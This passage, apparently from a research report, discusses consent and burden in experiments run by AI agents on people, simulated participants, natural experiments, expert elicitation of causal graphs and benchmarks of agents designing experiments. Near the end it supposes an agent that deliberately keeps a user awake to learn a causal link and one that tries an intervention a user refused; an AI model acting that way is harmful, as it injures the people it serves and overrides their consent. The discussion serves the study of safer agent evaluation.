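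Hurst's requirement of permission from a community's authorities is useful because asking everyone in a large community is impossible. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView could have considered effects that no single member would, such as whether people would still trust each other's stories. But their permission should supplement individual members' consent, not replace it, because a member may object to something the moderators accept.

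### Who bears the burden of exploration

When an agent experiments with one user for that user's benefit, the same person bears the burden and gets the answer. With many users, the first to try an option take the risk, and later users benefit from what the agent learned. Each user would therefore prefer that the others take part. If they all refuse, nobody learns anything, but that loss does not justify experimenting on people without their consent.

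An agent that minimizes cost can distribute experiments unfairly. If it measures an intervention's cost by the payment people demand, it will experiment mostly on those who accept the least, who are often poor. The same happens if a company tests on users of its free version because they are less likely to leave or complain. Their consent may also be less voluntary if they can't afford another assistant. Cost per person is therefore a poor way to choose participants, even when it helps the agent decide which experiment to run.

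An agent needs enough people from each group to learn what works for that group, so equal chances of selection don't solve the problem either. Suppose 5% of an assistant's 100,000 users work night shifts, and the company wants to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations separately for shift workers and for everyone else. Each trial needs 784 people. That is 16% of the 5,000 shift workers but only 0.8% of the other 95,000 users, so a shift worker is 19 times as likely to take part. Leaving shift workers out would spare them the burden, but the assistant would then treat them according to results from people who don't work nights.

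McKee describes the same difficulty in fairness research, where developers need data from marginalized groups to make systems work for those groups, but collecting it exposes them to new risks. Larger samples from a small group are easier to defend if its members help choose the question and are the first to benefit from the answer. The company can also limit how many experiments each person joins, and consider earlier burdens when it decides whom to invite next. For the shift workers, a limit of one trial per person would allow at most six trials of this size, even if everyone agreed to take part.

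## Simulated people and other substitutes for experiments

An agent could spare people these burdens if it could learn what it needs without intervening on anyone. It might experiment on simulated participants, which are language models prompted or trained to answer as a person would. It might also study the effects of a change that happened for other reasons, or ask someone who already knows what causes what.

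The sleep assistant's log fits all six causal orders equally well, so a model that predicts the effect of a lock has to use information about other people, such as published trials. That information may not apply to this user or this lock.

### From a profile to an effect

The usual method starts with a profile of a person, with details such as age, education, politics and answers to a few survey questions. The experimenter gives a language model the profile and a description of either the treatment or the control condition, then asks how this person would respond. The experimenter repeats this for many profiles, and the difference between the average answers in the two conditions is the simulated effect.

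More detailed profiles can make the answers more accurate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a project that built simulated participants from in-depth interviews with 1,000 people. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive, but an experimenter needs to know how answers change after an intervention, and there was none during those two weeks.

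### Direction and size

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared three models with 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these people, 244 saw an AI-generated label, such as "Unverified" or "Accurate", with each headline. For every human rating, each model received the person's profile, the headline and any label, and gave its own rating.

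| | Variation in ratings explained by the labels | Preference for headlines from one's own political side |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 points |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.1% | 0.18 points |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.8% | About 0 |

The labels raised people's ratings on average, and all three models got this direction right. GPT-5.2 also came close to the size of the effect in people, but the labels explained over 50 times as much of the variation in Llama's ratings as in people's. Part of that gap may arise because Llama's ratings vary less for other reasons, so the same shift explains more of their variation. The human trial was needed to find out which model to trust.

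Hullman and colleagues report similar problems in a much larger comparison covering 156 experiments in psychology and management. Models reproduced up to 81% of main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human results were not significant.

The review also cites *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) as evidence about predicting human behaviour, because a model in it predicted the sign of 10 out of 12 causal effects. But no humans took part in that study. The researchers had GPT-4 agents act out four scenarios, including a bail hearing and two people bargaining over a mug, then asked GPT-4 to predict how each of 12 causes had affected the outcome. Its estimates were on average 13.2 times too large. GPT-4 was also predicting agents that ran on GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would predict people.

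Models can also underestimate effects. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reconstructed experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. This information shifted people's beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations, but shifted the beliefs of participants simulated with the recent model Claude Sonnet 5.5 by only 0.065.

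When the true effect is small, a simulation can match it closely just by predicting no effect. Shao and colleagues counted a simulated effect as a match if it was within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect, after allowing for sampling error. In an archive of 70 survey experiments, GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects, but a forecast of no effect would have matched 42 of those 58. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 can predict treatment effects, since a simulation that ignored the treatments would have produced fewer than two such matches by luck.

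### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

When developers have no human trial to compare with, they often check whether simulated answers look like real ones. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested this check with three small models on a trial of 11 climate interventions with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Across countries, the correlation between errors in the simulated answers and errors in the estimated effects was only 0.10.

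Making simulated answers more realistic can make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models real answers from similar people, the simulated answers became more accurate, but the error in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku, the average error in the estimated effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points on a 100-point scale.

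One reason is that the models exaggerated the link between attitudes and actions. The correlation between believing in climate change and working on an environmental task was 0.11 in people but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. A simulated user who agrees that sleep is important may therefore go to bed on time more reliably than a real user who agrees.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in predicting the result of a Swedish trial, where a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on other vaccination studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training on a fifth of the trial's own participants made the predicted vaccination rates much more accurate, but the models reproduced the random error in that small sample. The raw difference in the sample was only 1.6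 points, and the models predicted effects of 1.6 to 2.8 points.

### When a simulated effect equals a real one

Simulated answers don't have to equal human answers to be useful. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, treat them as surrogates, like the blood tests that some medical trials use in place of later illness. They prove that simulated outcomes can give the average effect on real people under two conditions:

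- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same profile and the same simulated outcome, the treatment makes no further difference to the real outcome.
- **Comparability.** Simulated outcomes have the same relationship to real outcomes in the new experiment as in the human data used for calibration, and the human data cover the same range of profiles and simulated outcomes.

The experimenter first uses the human data to learn a calibration function:

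μ(x, y*) = average real outcome for people with profile x and simulated outcome y*

The effect is then the average of μ over simulated people with the treatment, minus its average over simulated people without it.

Suppose simulated users predict that a nightly lock will raise mood by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. In earlier trials of bedtime reminders, each additional simulated point corresponded to 0.4 real points. The calibrated estimate of the lock's effect is therefore 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 points. If the lock also takes away company that real users miss but simulated users don't, surrogacy fails and 0.6 is too high.

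Random variation in a model's answers can also bias the result. Under a simple linear model, if the random variation is as large as the meaningful variation, calibrating on one answer per person recovers only half of the effect. Averaging ten answers per person raises this to 1/(1 + 1/10) ≈ 91%.

Persson and colleagues tried the method on 417 tests by the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. Headlines phrased as questions reduced the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. Uncalibrated answers from GPT-4o-mini gave a reduction of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. The two more flexible calibration methods recovered 62% and 68%. The remaining gap was within sampling error, so these results don't show whether the methods removed the bias completely.

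### Correcting a simulation with a small trial

A small human trial of the lock itself gives a more reliable correction. Suppose 200 volunteers take part and a random half get the lock. The developer also simulates these 200 people and 10,000 others from the same population, again giving half of each group the lock.

| Average mood | Locked | Not locked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers from the 200 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
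| Simulated answers for the 200 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Simulated answers for the 10,000 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 1.5 |

Hullman and colleagues describe a method called prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human result and adjusts it:

corrected effect = 0.4 − λ × (1.8 − 1.5)

The weight λ is estimated from the data and is near zero if the simulation can't predict people's moods. If λ is 0.5, the corrected effect is 0.25 points. The simulated difference was larger among the 200 than among the 10,000, which suggests that the volunteers with the lock were, by chance, people who would have been in a better mood anyway. The simulation's general exaggeration affects both simulated differences equally, so it cancels out on average.

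The correction makes the estimate more precise, but usually only slightly. If n real people and N additional simulated people take part, and simulated and real outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the trial is as precise as an ordinary trial with this many people:

n / (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

With a correlation of 0.4, the 200 volunteers are as informative as about 237 would be without the simulation. Matching 400 would take a correlation of about 0.71. In the Swedish vaccination trial, Batistoni and colleagues increased the effective sample size by at most 15%, and a simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did about as well. Hullman and colleagues report a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions made 10,000 human decisions as informative as at most 11,275. A gain of 15% would reduce the trial of 784 people in the earlier example to about 682,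 so most of the participants would still be needed.

### Why past success says little about a new intervention

Persson and colleagues' test of surrogacy checks whether calibrated predictions match the average real outcome in each group. The test needs human outcomes, so it can only cover treatments people have already tried. A simulation could pass it for ten kinds of bedtime reminder and still fail for a lock, because a lock, unlike a reminder, takes away the user's company.

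Past success may also come from memorized results. GPT-4o put the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, which matched the published estimate, but Batistoni and colleagues point out that the model was trained after publication. It may have reproduced the result from its training data instead of predicting it, which would not be possible for a new intervention with no published result.

An agent therefore has the least reason to trust a simulation when it most needs an experiment. Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the size of a human trial that minimizes its cost plus the expected loss from a wrong decision. This favours larger trials when a wrong decision would do more harm or the treatment is unlike earlier ones.

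### Where simulation is safest

Simulated participants can help test the wording of a question even if their answers are inaccurate. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gives a draft study to 50 simulated people and looks for conflicting interpretations in the models' written reasoning. One draft question asked how often people encountered AI-generated content. Some simulated participants chose "rarely" because they doubted that they would recognize it, so the question mixed up exposure to AI-generated content with the ability to detect it. A researcher can recognize this flaw whether or not a real person would answer that way. Twelve researchers who tried the tool on their own studies found it useful.

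The sleep assistant could use the same method to check its daily mood question or its request for consent, as long as it looks only for misunderstandings.

Another fairly safe use of simulated people is to choose which interventions to test on real people first, as Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. Their simulations of three foreign-policy experiments predicted the direction of the effect correctly in all three when people decided alone, and in five of six comparisons when people decided in groups.

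Statistical significance in a simulation is a poor basis for this choice. Suppose four of 20 possible messages work, and a simulation shows significant effects for 81% of those that work and 83% of those that don't. A developer who kept only the messages with significant effects would keep about 17, and the share that work would be no higher than before. Ranking messages by predicted effect is more promising, since GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the human effects in the archive of 70 experiments. A developer could test the top half on people, plus a few randomly chosen messages from the bottom half to see how often the ranking misses a good one. A harmful result in simulation can also be a reason to drop an intervention, but a harmless result isn't evidence that the intervention is safe.

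### Natural experiments

Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which something other than a study changes people's lives in roughly the way an experimenter would have. For example, the economists Osea Giuntella and Fabrizio Mazzonna compared Americans on either side of time-zone borders. The sun sets an hour later by the clock on one side, but work and school start at about the same clock time on both. People on the side with the later sunset slept about 19 minutes less per night.

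To estimate the effect of sleep on mood, a researcher could divide the difference in mood across the border by the difference in sleep. This assumes that people on the two sides are otherwise alike, and that the border affects mood only through sleep. The second assumption would fail if lighter evenings also improved mood by letting people spend more time outdoors.

The sleep assistant's developer might get a similar opportunity if a faulty update locked some users out of the assistant for a week. Comparing those users with the others would be almost as good as a randomized trial if the fault affected them for reasons unrelated to sleep or mood. But if it affected only old phones, the two groups might differ in income, working hours and much else. The developer could compare the groups' moods before the fault, but couldn't rule out every difference.

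### Asking experts about the causal graph

An agent can also ask people what causes what, instead of what they prefer. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) describes a method that starts with many candidate causal graphs and gives each one a probability based on observational data. It then picks two variables, A and B, and asks an expert whether A directly causes B, B directly causes A, or neither.

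The method assumes that the expert can make mistakes, especially about weak effects. It models each answer in two steps:

P(expert reports a link) = σ(β₁ × evidence for a link)

P(expert says A causes B, given a link) = σ(β₂ × evidence for A → B over B → A)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and the evidence comes from the strength of the arrows in a candidate graph. Larger values of β₁ and β₂ mean the expert is more reliable. After each answer, the method updates every graph's probability by Bayes' rule. A wrong answer makes the true graph less likely but doesn't exclude it.

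The method chooses questions about the pair of variables with the highest expected information gain. Robots can use the same measure to choose questions about preferences.

Suppose the assistant considers its six causal orders equally likely and asks a sleep specialist about late use (U) and short sleep (S). The specialist gives the right direction 80% of the time, the wrong direction 10% and "neither" 10%. If the specialist says that U causes S, the probability that U comes before S rises from 50% to 89%. A question about mood and either U or S would then provide 0.42 bits of information. Asking a second, equally reliable specialist about U and S would provide only 0.19 bits.

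Bonilla and colleagues tested the method on 853 measurements of 11 proteins in human cells. After 40 questions to an expert, the candidate graphs had on average about 14 fewer errors, judged against a reference network of 17 arrows. But 11 proteins form only 55 pairs, so 40 questions could cover most of them. The expert was also simulated, and its answers came from the reference network with some random error.

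The method treats each answer as independent evidence, but real experts who trained on the same textbook may share a misconception, and asking more of them would only make the agent more confident in it. Bonilla and colleagues prove that the method eventually finds the right graph, up to what the observational data leave open, but only if the right answer to every question is the most likely one. The method also assumes there are no hidden common causes, so an expert cannot report that night shifts affect both sleep and mood. An assistant should therefore let experts add variables to the graph as well as arrows.

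## How well present AI agents choose and run experiments

Expert advice and existing data leave open some questions that only a new experiment can answer. An agent then has to pick a good experiment, interpret the result correctly and act on it. Researchers have mostly tested these skills in simulated worlds, where they know the right answer, but AI agents have also begun to run studies on real people.

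### Finding the arrows in a small graph

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tests language models on a task much like the one in the theory of causal graphs. In each test, the agent must work out a hidden graph of four to seven variables and five to nine arrows, with no hidden common causes. Every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus bell-shaped noise. The agent first sees 15 to 50 observations with uninformative variable names. It can then set one variable at a time, and each intervention yields 10 to 25 new samples. It gets as many interventions as the graph's verification number, plus up to two spares. It then submits a graph, which may include undirected links.

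The main score combines precision, the share of submitted arrows that are right, with recall, the share of true arrows that the agent found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the true graph has six arrows and an agent submits four, three of them correct, its precision is 75%, its recall 50% and its F1 60%. Because F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, an agent can't score well by submitting only the one arrow it is surest of, or by guessing an arrow between every pair of variables.

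| | Precision with interventions | Recall with interventions | F1 from observation only | F1 with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical algorithm | 66.9% | 32.8% | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graphs, ignoring the data | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 23.6% |

The classical algorithm tests for conditional independences and then applies rules such as Meek's. For each intervention, it greedily sets the variable with the most undirected links and checks which neighbours respond. These interventions raised its F1 by 29 points. The language models did poorly by comparison, gaining almost nothing from their interventions. Sonnet's score fell, but Deb and colleagues tested that fall for significance at only two of the six difficulty levels, where it could have been chance.

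Sonnet did better than the algorithm at the two levels with the least data, where agents got 15 observations and 10 samples per intervention. It scored 36.9% against 30.7% with five variables, and 31.9% against 15.2% with seven, though each level had only eight graphs. Data about one person are usually scarce too, so these levels may be the more relevant comparison.

Giving the models statistical tools lowered their F1 to 28.0% and 18.8%. They ran more tests on the data they already had and made fewer interventions. They still scored 100% for efficiency, which compares the number of interventions used with the minimum needed, so an agent that never intervenes also scores 100%.

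GPT-5.4 did no better than random graphs, partly because the hidden graphs have so many arrows that a randomly guessed arrow is often correct. With sparser graphs, random guessing scored only 16.9%. Deb and colleagues call their results "a benchmark audit and calibration report". They tested two models with one prompt design each, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

### Repairing a system in 15 experiments

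Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, tested some of these newer models on a harder task. The output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped, and the agent has to find out why and recommend a fix. It can measure 26 signals and change about 25 controls. In each of 15 experiments, it either measures 400 units as they are or applies any combination of settings to 400 new ones. The benchmark grades the recommended fix by simulating it:

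benefit = (outcome with the agent's fix − outcome with no change) / (outcome with the best fix − outcome with no change)

The benchmark accepts an answer only if the fix works, meaning its benefit is at least 0.9, and the agent's explanation of the cause is largely right. Over three runs, it accepted 43% of answers from GPT-6 Astra, 32% from GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% from Claude Opus 5.5.

The simulator can grade every experiment as if it were the final answer, so Chen and colleagues could see where each investigation went wrong. The table shows the share of first-run investigations that reached each point.

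| | Tested a control that affects the cause | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Tried a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Average of 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

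Agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so in this task they were much better at acting on good evidence than at gathering it. The two GPT models usually found a right control but often missed the right dose or a second control that the fix needed. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test the right control at all, or tested it only in the wrong direction.

In a second set of tasks, agents know the causal question or decision in advance and normally get four turns. The best agent got 94% of the harder tasks right. When Chen and colleagues removed the turn limit, agents sometimes failed to act on evidence they had. In 35% of the failed attempts, they had already produced strong evidence for the right answer, according to a language model that agreed with a human on 85% of a sample.

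On the repair task, a simple script found a working fix in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. The script measured one batch, ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tested the top three in both directions and then adjusted the dose. The comparison slightly favors the script, because it kept all its data in memory, while agents saw only their latest result and their own notes unless they wrote code to reread the stored data. When GPT-6 Astra could see its full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Developers can improve record-keeping without needing a better model.

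The benchmark also assigns causal roles to the controls at random, so knowledge of greenhouses doesn't help. An assistant starts with a lot of knowledge about sleep, so it might choose better experiments than these scores suggest. But the benchmark's 15 experiments on 400 units produce 6,000 observations, which would take more than 16 years to collect from one user at one observation a night.

The agents did worst when a treatment helped one group and harmed another, like the lock that helps 70% of users and harms the rest. In these cases, the agent had to treat people according to a measured marker and also fix a second cause. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 6% of the time, and the other two leading models never did. Claude Opus 5.5 found exactly the right rule for the groups three times but left out the second cause each time. Developers should therefore build in a check for groups that respond differently,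 rather than rely on the agent to add one.

### Causes that work only together

Some effects occur only when two causes are present together. For example, a person might have a good day only if they both eat dinner early and lock their phone. An agent that tests one change at a time will conclude that neither matters.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) studies how adults and LLMs experiment, using a machine that certain objects switch on. Under an OR rule, any one of these objects is enough, while an AND rule requires a combination. In earlier studies, adults who only watched demonstrations tended to assume an OR rule, while preschool children readily inferred an AND rule from suitable evidence. In the new study, adults chose which objects to test and when to stop, and they did well on AND rules too, using relatively few but informative tests.

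*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) gives language models the same tasks to test whether being able to intervene is enough for causal discovery. It cites a 2025 study that suggests it is not, because language-model agents reliably inferred OR rules but failed on AND rules, much as adults did when they could only watch.

Some newer models have partly overcome this. In the repair task, GPT-6 Astra fixed 61% of the systems in which two controls mainly worked together, GPT-6.1 Sol fixed 50%, and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed only 3%. The GPT figures are rough because they come from three runs on six systems.

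### Imagined interventions

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the usual ways of training language models cannot make them good at this. Two causal problems can be almost identical as text and still have opposite answers. Roy and Parbhoo prove that the difference between a model's scores for two such cases is at most

B × κ × √(2δ)

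where B limits the size of the learned weights, κ limits the size of the model's internal representations, and δ measures how different the two cases look to the model. For graphs with d variables, δ shrinks like 1/d², so the largest possible difference shrinks like 1/d. With 24 variables it is a quarter of what it is with six. The proof assumes that training hardly changes the model's internal representations. Training can change them substantially, so the theorem does not show that every trained model must fail.

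Their alternative leaves the final decision to a separate program. The language model proposes several candidate graphs, and the program picks the yes-or-no question that would best distinguish them, such as whether intervening on late use would change mood. The model answers, and the program multiplies the probability of each graph that predicted this answer by 0.9 and that of every other graph by 0.1, then rescales. If two graphs start out equally likely and only one predicts the model's answers, its probability rises to 90% after one answer and about 99% after two. As with expert advice, several answers may share the same mistake.

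Roy and Parbhoo tested the method on a benchmark where models judge whether a causal claim must follow from a list of correlations and independences. GLM-5.1 scored an F1 of 34.2% when asked directly and 93.2% with the method. Like the effect of full histories in the repair task, this improvement suggests that agents benefit when software keeps track of the evidence.

However, nobody ran an experiment. The model predicted the result of each imagined intervention from the same list of correlations, so its answers could not contain new information about the world. The benchmark can be solved without new information, because the correct answers depend only on what holds in every graph that fits the list. An assistant that imagined interventions in this way using its 200-day log would still have six possible causal orders.

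Other parts of Roy and Parbhoo's paper are weaker. Its main example of two non-equivalent graphs is a chain and a fork, like U → S → M and U ← S → M, but these belong to the same equivalence class. Its formula for the number of questions implies that one question is enough to choose among eight graphs if the model errs 10% of the time, but a single yes-or-no answer cannot single out one of eight. On a larger benchmark, with up to 24 variables, the paper reports 83% accuracy in one table and 86% in another, compared with 52% for a model trained on the task. The right answer to every question in that benchmark is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%.

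### Learning to experiment by comparison

An agent can also learn from practice which experiments are useful. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a small language model to propose interventions on simulated systems. The agent starts with the causal graph and has to learn how each variable responds to its direct causes.

At each step, the language model proposes four interventions, such as setting the second variable to 1.3. The training program tries each one on the simulator and measures how much the result improves a copy of the agent's predictions. It adds small bonuses for variables the agent predicts badly and for variety. The best proposal becomes the official experiment, and the language model learns from the best and the worst by minimizing

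−log σ( β × [ log(π(best)/π₀(best)) − log(π(worst)/π₀(worst)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model gives to a proposal, π₀ is the probability from an earlier copy of the model, and β is a constant. Minimizing this makes the best proposal more likely relative to the worst.

The formula uses only the ranking of the proposals, which is useful because the agent gains less from each experiment as it learns. In the simulations, the average gain fell about 500-fold during training, but the ranking of the proposals stayed similar. A method that tries to predict the size of the gain has to keep adjusting to this decline. On a system of five variables, ACE ended with a median prediction error of 0.61. The error was 2.06 for a method that predicted the size of the gain, with the same rewards, 1.99 for choosing interventions by expected information gain, and 2.21 for choosing at random.

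The results were less stable on a system of 30 variables. ACE's lowest error during training averaged 1.95, compared with about 5.8 for simple methods, but its final error was 4.13 and varied widely across three runs.

Training ACE directly on people would be a bad idea. At each step, the simulator runs all four proposed experiments, but the budget counts only the one that the agent adopts. With people, the other three would be real experiments too. Cooper and Velasquez note that a trained agent no longer needs these trials, so a developer could train it in simulation first if the simulation is realistic enough.

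ACE's learned strategy would also need to change. In the five-variable system, it made 99.8% of its interventions on two variables, the direct causes of the variable that was hardest to predict. That is efficient, but with a person it could mean disturbing the same part of their life night after night. The developer could subtract a penalty for burden from each proposal's score. Because the burden on a person doesn't shrink as the agent learns, the ranking would no longer stay the same during training, and less burdensome interventions would gradually move up, as they should.

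### Studies that agents ran on real people

The Australian company Explore Science built a system of more than 50 AI agents that worked together on psychology research. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes three studies it produced on visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. Researchers gave it two existing tasks and a questionnaire, already set up online with a consent form. The system chose the hypotheses, calculated how many people it needed, set the recruitment criteria, analysed the data and wrote three papers.

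The three studies shared one round of data collection, with 288 people. The system took about 17 hours per study, not counting data collection. Computing cost about $114 per study, and participants were paid about $4,500 in total, or $16 each. When analysis is this cheap, participants are the main expense, so an agent has a financial reason as well as an ethical one to reuse data.

The main results were negative. Performance on the memory task didn't predict performance on mental rotation, for example, and people with more vivid mental images showed no greater carry-over from one trial to the next. The system calculated that it needed 566 people for the third study, but only 277 provided usable data, so its finding of negligible relationships is less certain than planned. Expert reviewers praised the statistics and the coverage of earlier research, but they also found misrepresented theories,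 claims that the data did not support and inconsistent participant numbers.

Wehr and colleagues believed this was the first experiment with human participants that an AI system had run from start to finish. *AI4Research* (2025), a survey of AI in science, describes a separate automated trial with 1,193 people, in which AI handled recruitment, random assignment, treatment and data collection. That trial replicated eight classical hypotheses, whereas Explore Science's system came up with its own hypotheses.

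A newer system, Auto-Psych, also uses each result to choose the next experiment. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) started it with existing psychological theories written as computer programs. It selects the questions on which the theories disagree most, asks people online, writes new theories that fit the answers better, and repeats the process.

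Auto-Psych worked in three areas but ran live experiments in only two. In one, 359 people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. In the other, 1,659 people guessed which object a speaker meant by a word such as "glasses". For the third area, how people generalize from a few example numbers, the system used 272,700 answers that earlier researchers had collected.

| | Explore Science's system | Auto-Psych |
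|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval | An Australian research ethics committee | Stanford University's review board |
| Funding | The company itself | Gift funds and computing credits from Google, and partly the US defence research agency DARPA |
| Fixed by researchers | Tasks, questionnaire and consent form | Type of experiment, templates and consent form |
| Chosen by the system | Hypotheses, sample size, recruitment criteria and analysis | Questions, new theories and analysis |
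| Launch | By hand, with two researchers monitoring messages from participants | By software, through a recruitment platform |

In all three areas, Auto-Psych found theories that predicted people's answers better than those it started with. The researchers checked this for the word-guessing task in a follow-up with 1,108 people, using a preregistered analysis. Two of the three new theories clearly beat the best earlier one. The best new theory had 17 adjustable parameters, compared with at most seven in the earlier ones. The researchers removed its parts one at a time and found that several were unnecessary, but that much of the added complexity did improve predictions.

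The live coin-flip study also had a template error, which showed people the questions in order of expected information instead of at random. If people became tired or bored, this would have most affected their answers to the least informative questions, which came last. A human reviewer can easily miss such an error too, but a system that launches one experiment after another can repeat it many times before anyone looks. The task here was harmless, but in an experiment on sleep or medication, it would be safer to run the first round on a few people and check it before continuing.

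Prystawski and colleagues also cite simulations in which random experiments sometimes led to better estimates than experiments chosen to separate existing theories. This can happen when all the theories are wrong in the same way, because questions on which they agree seem pointless even though the answers could reveal the shared error. An assistant could guard against this by choosing a few of its questions at random, though it should not choose burdensome interventions that way.

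Both systems could do very little to participants, because researchers had fixed the tasks and an ethics board had approved them. In effect, each agent was free to choose within an admissible set. The studies are good evidence that agents can recruit people, collect answers and analyse them, but hardly any evidence about how an agent would behave if some of its options could hurt someone.

### Burden, harm and refusal

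The simulated benchmarks do not fill this gap. Deb and colleagues count every intervention equally, whichever variable it sets. The repair task includes controls that make things worse, and one of its settings is clinical care. An agent that tries a harmful control on 400 simulated cases uses one of its 15 experiments but loses no points for the damage.

ACED's second set of tasks comes closer, because some of its questions ask for an action that improves one outcome without harming another, such as detecting disorders earlier without causing more false alarms. Across 17 models, agents got only 45% to 55% of these right, depending on their setup, the lowest accuracy for any type of decision. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 92% when it could write code. But the score depends only on the final choice, not on how the agent's experiments affected the protected outcome.

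A simulator already knows the effect of every intervention, so a benchmark could easily report a second score:

harm from experimenting = Σ over experiments of days affected × (risk of low mood during the experiment − usual risk)

Suppose using an assistant late at night affects a user's sleep, which in turn affects their mood. The user's mood is low on 16% of days without late use, 54% of days with it, and 35% of days overall. One agent locks the assistant for 80 nights, while another starts a conversation at midnight on 80 nights to keep the user up. Each sees the rate of low days change by 19 percentage points from the overall rate and infers the same causal link. They get the same F1 score, even though the first agent prevents about 15 low days and the second causes about 15.

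ACED does not test whether agents respect a refusal, because its software prevents them from intervening on off-limits variables. A benchmark could test this by having a simulated user refuse an intervention that remains technically possible, then counting how often agents try it anyway. The most useful cases would be those in which the refused experiment is also the most informative one.
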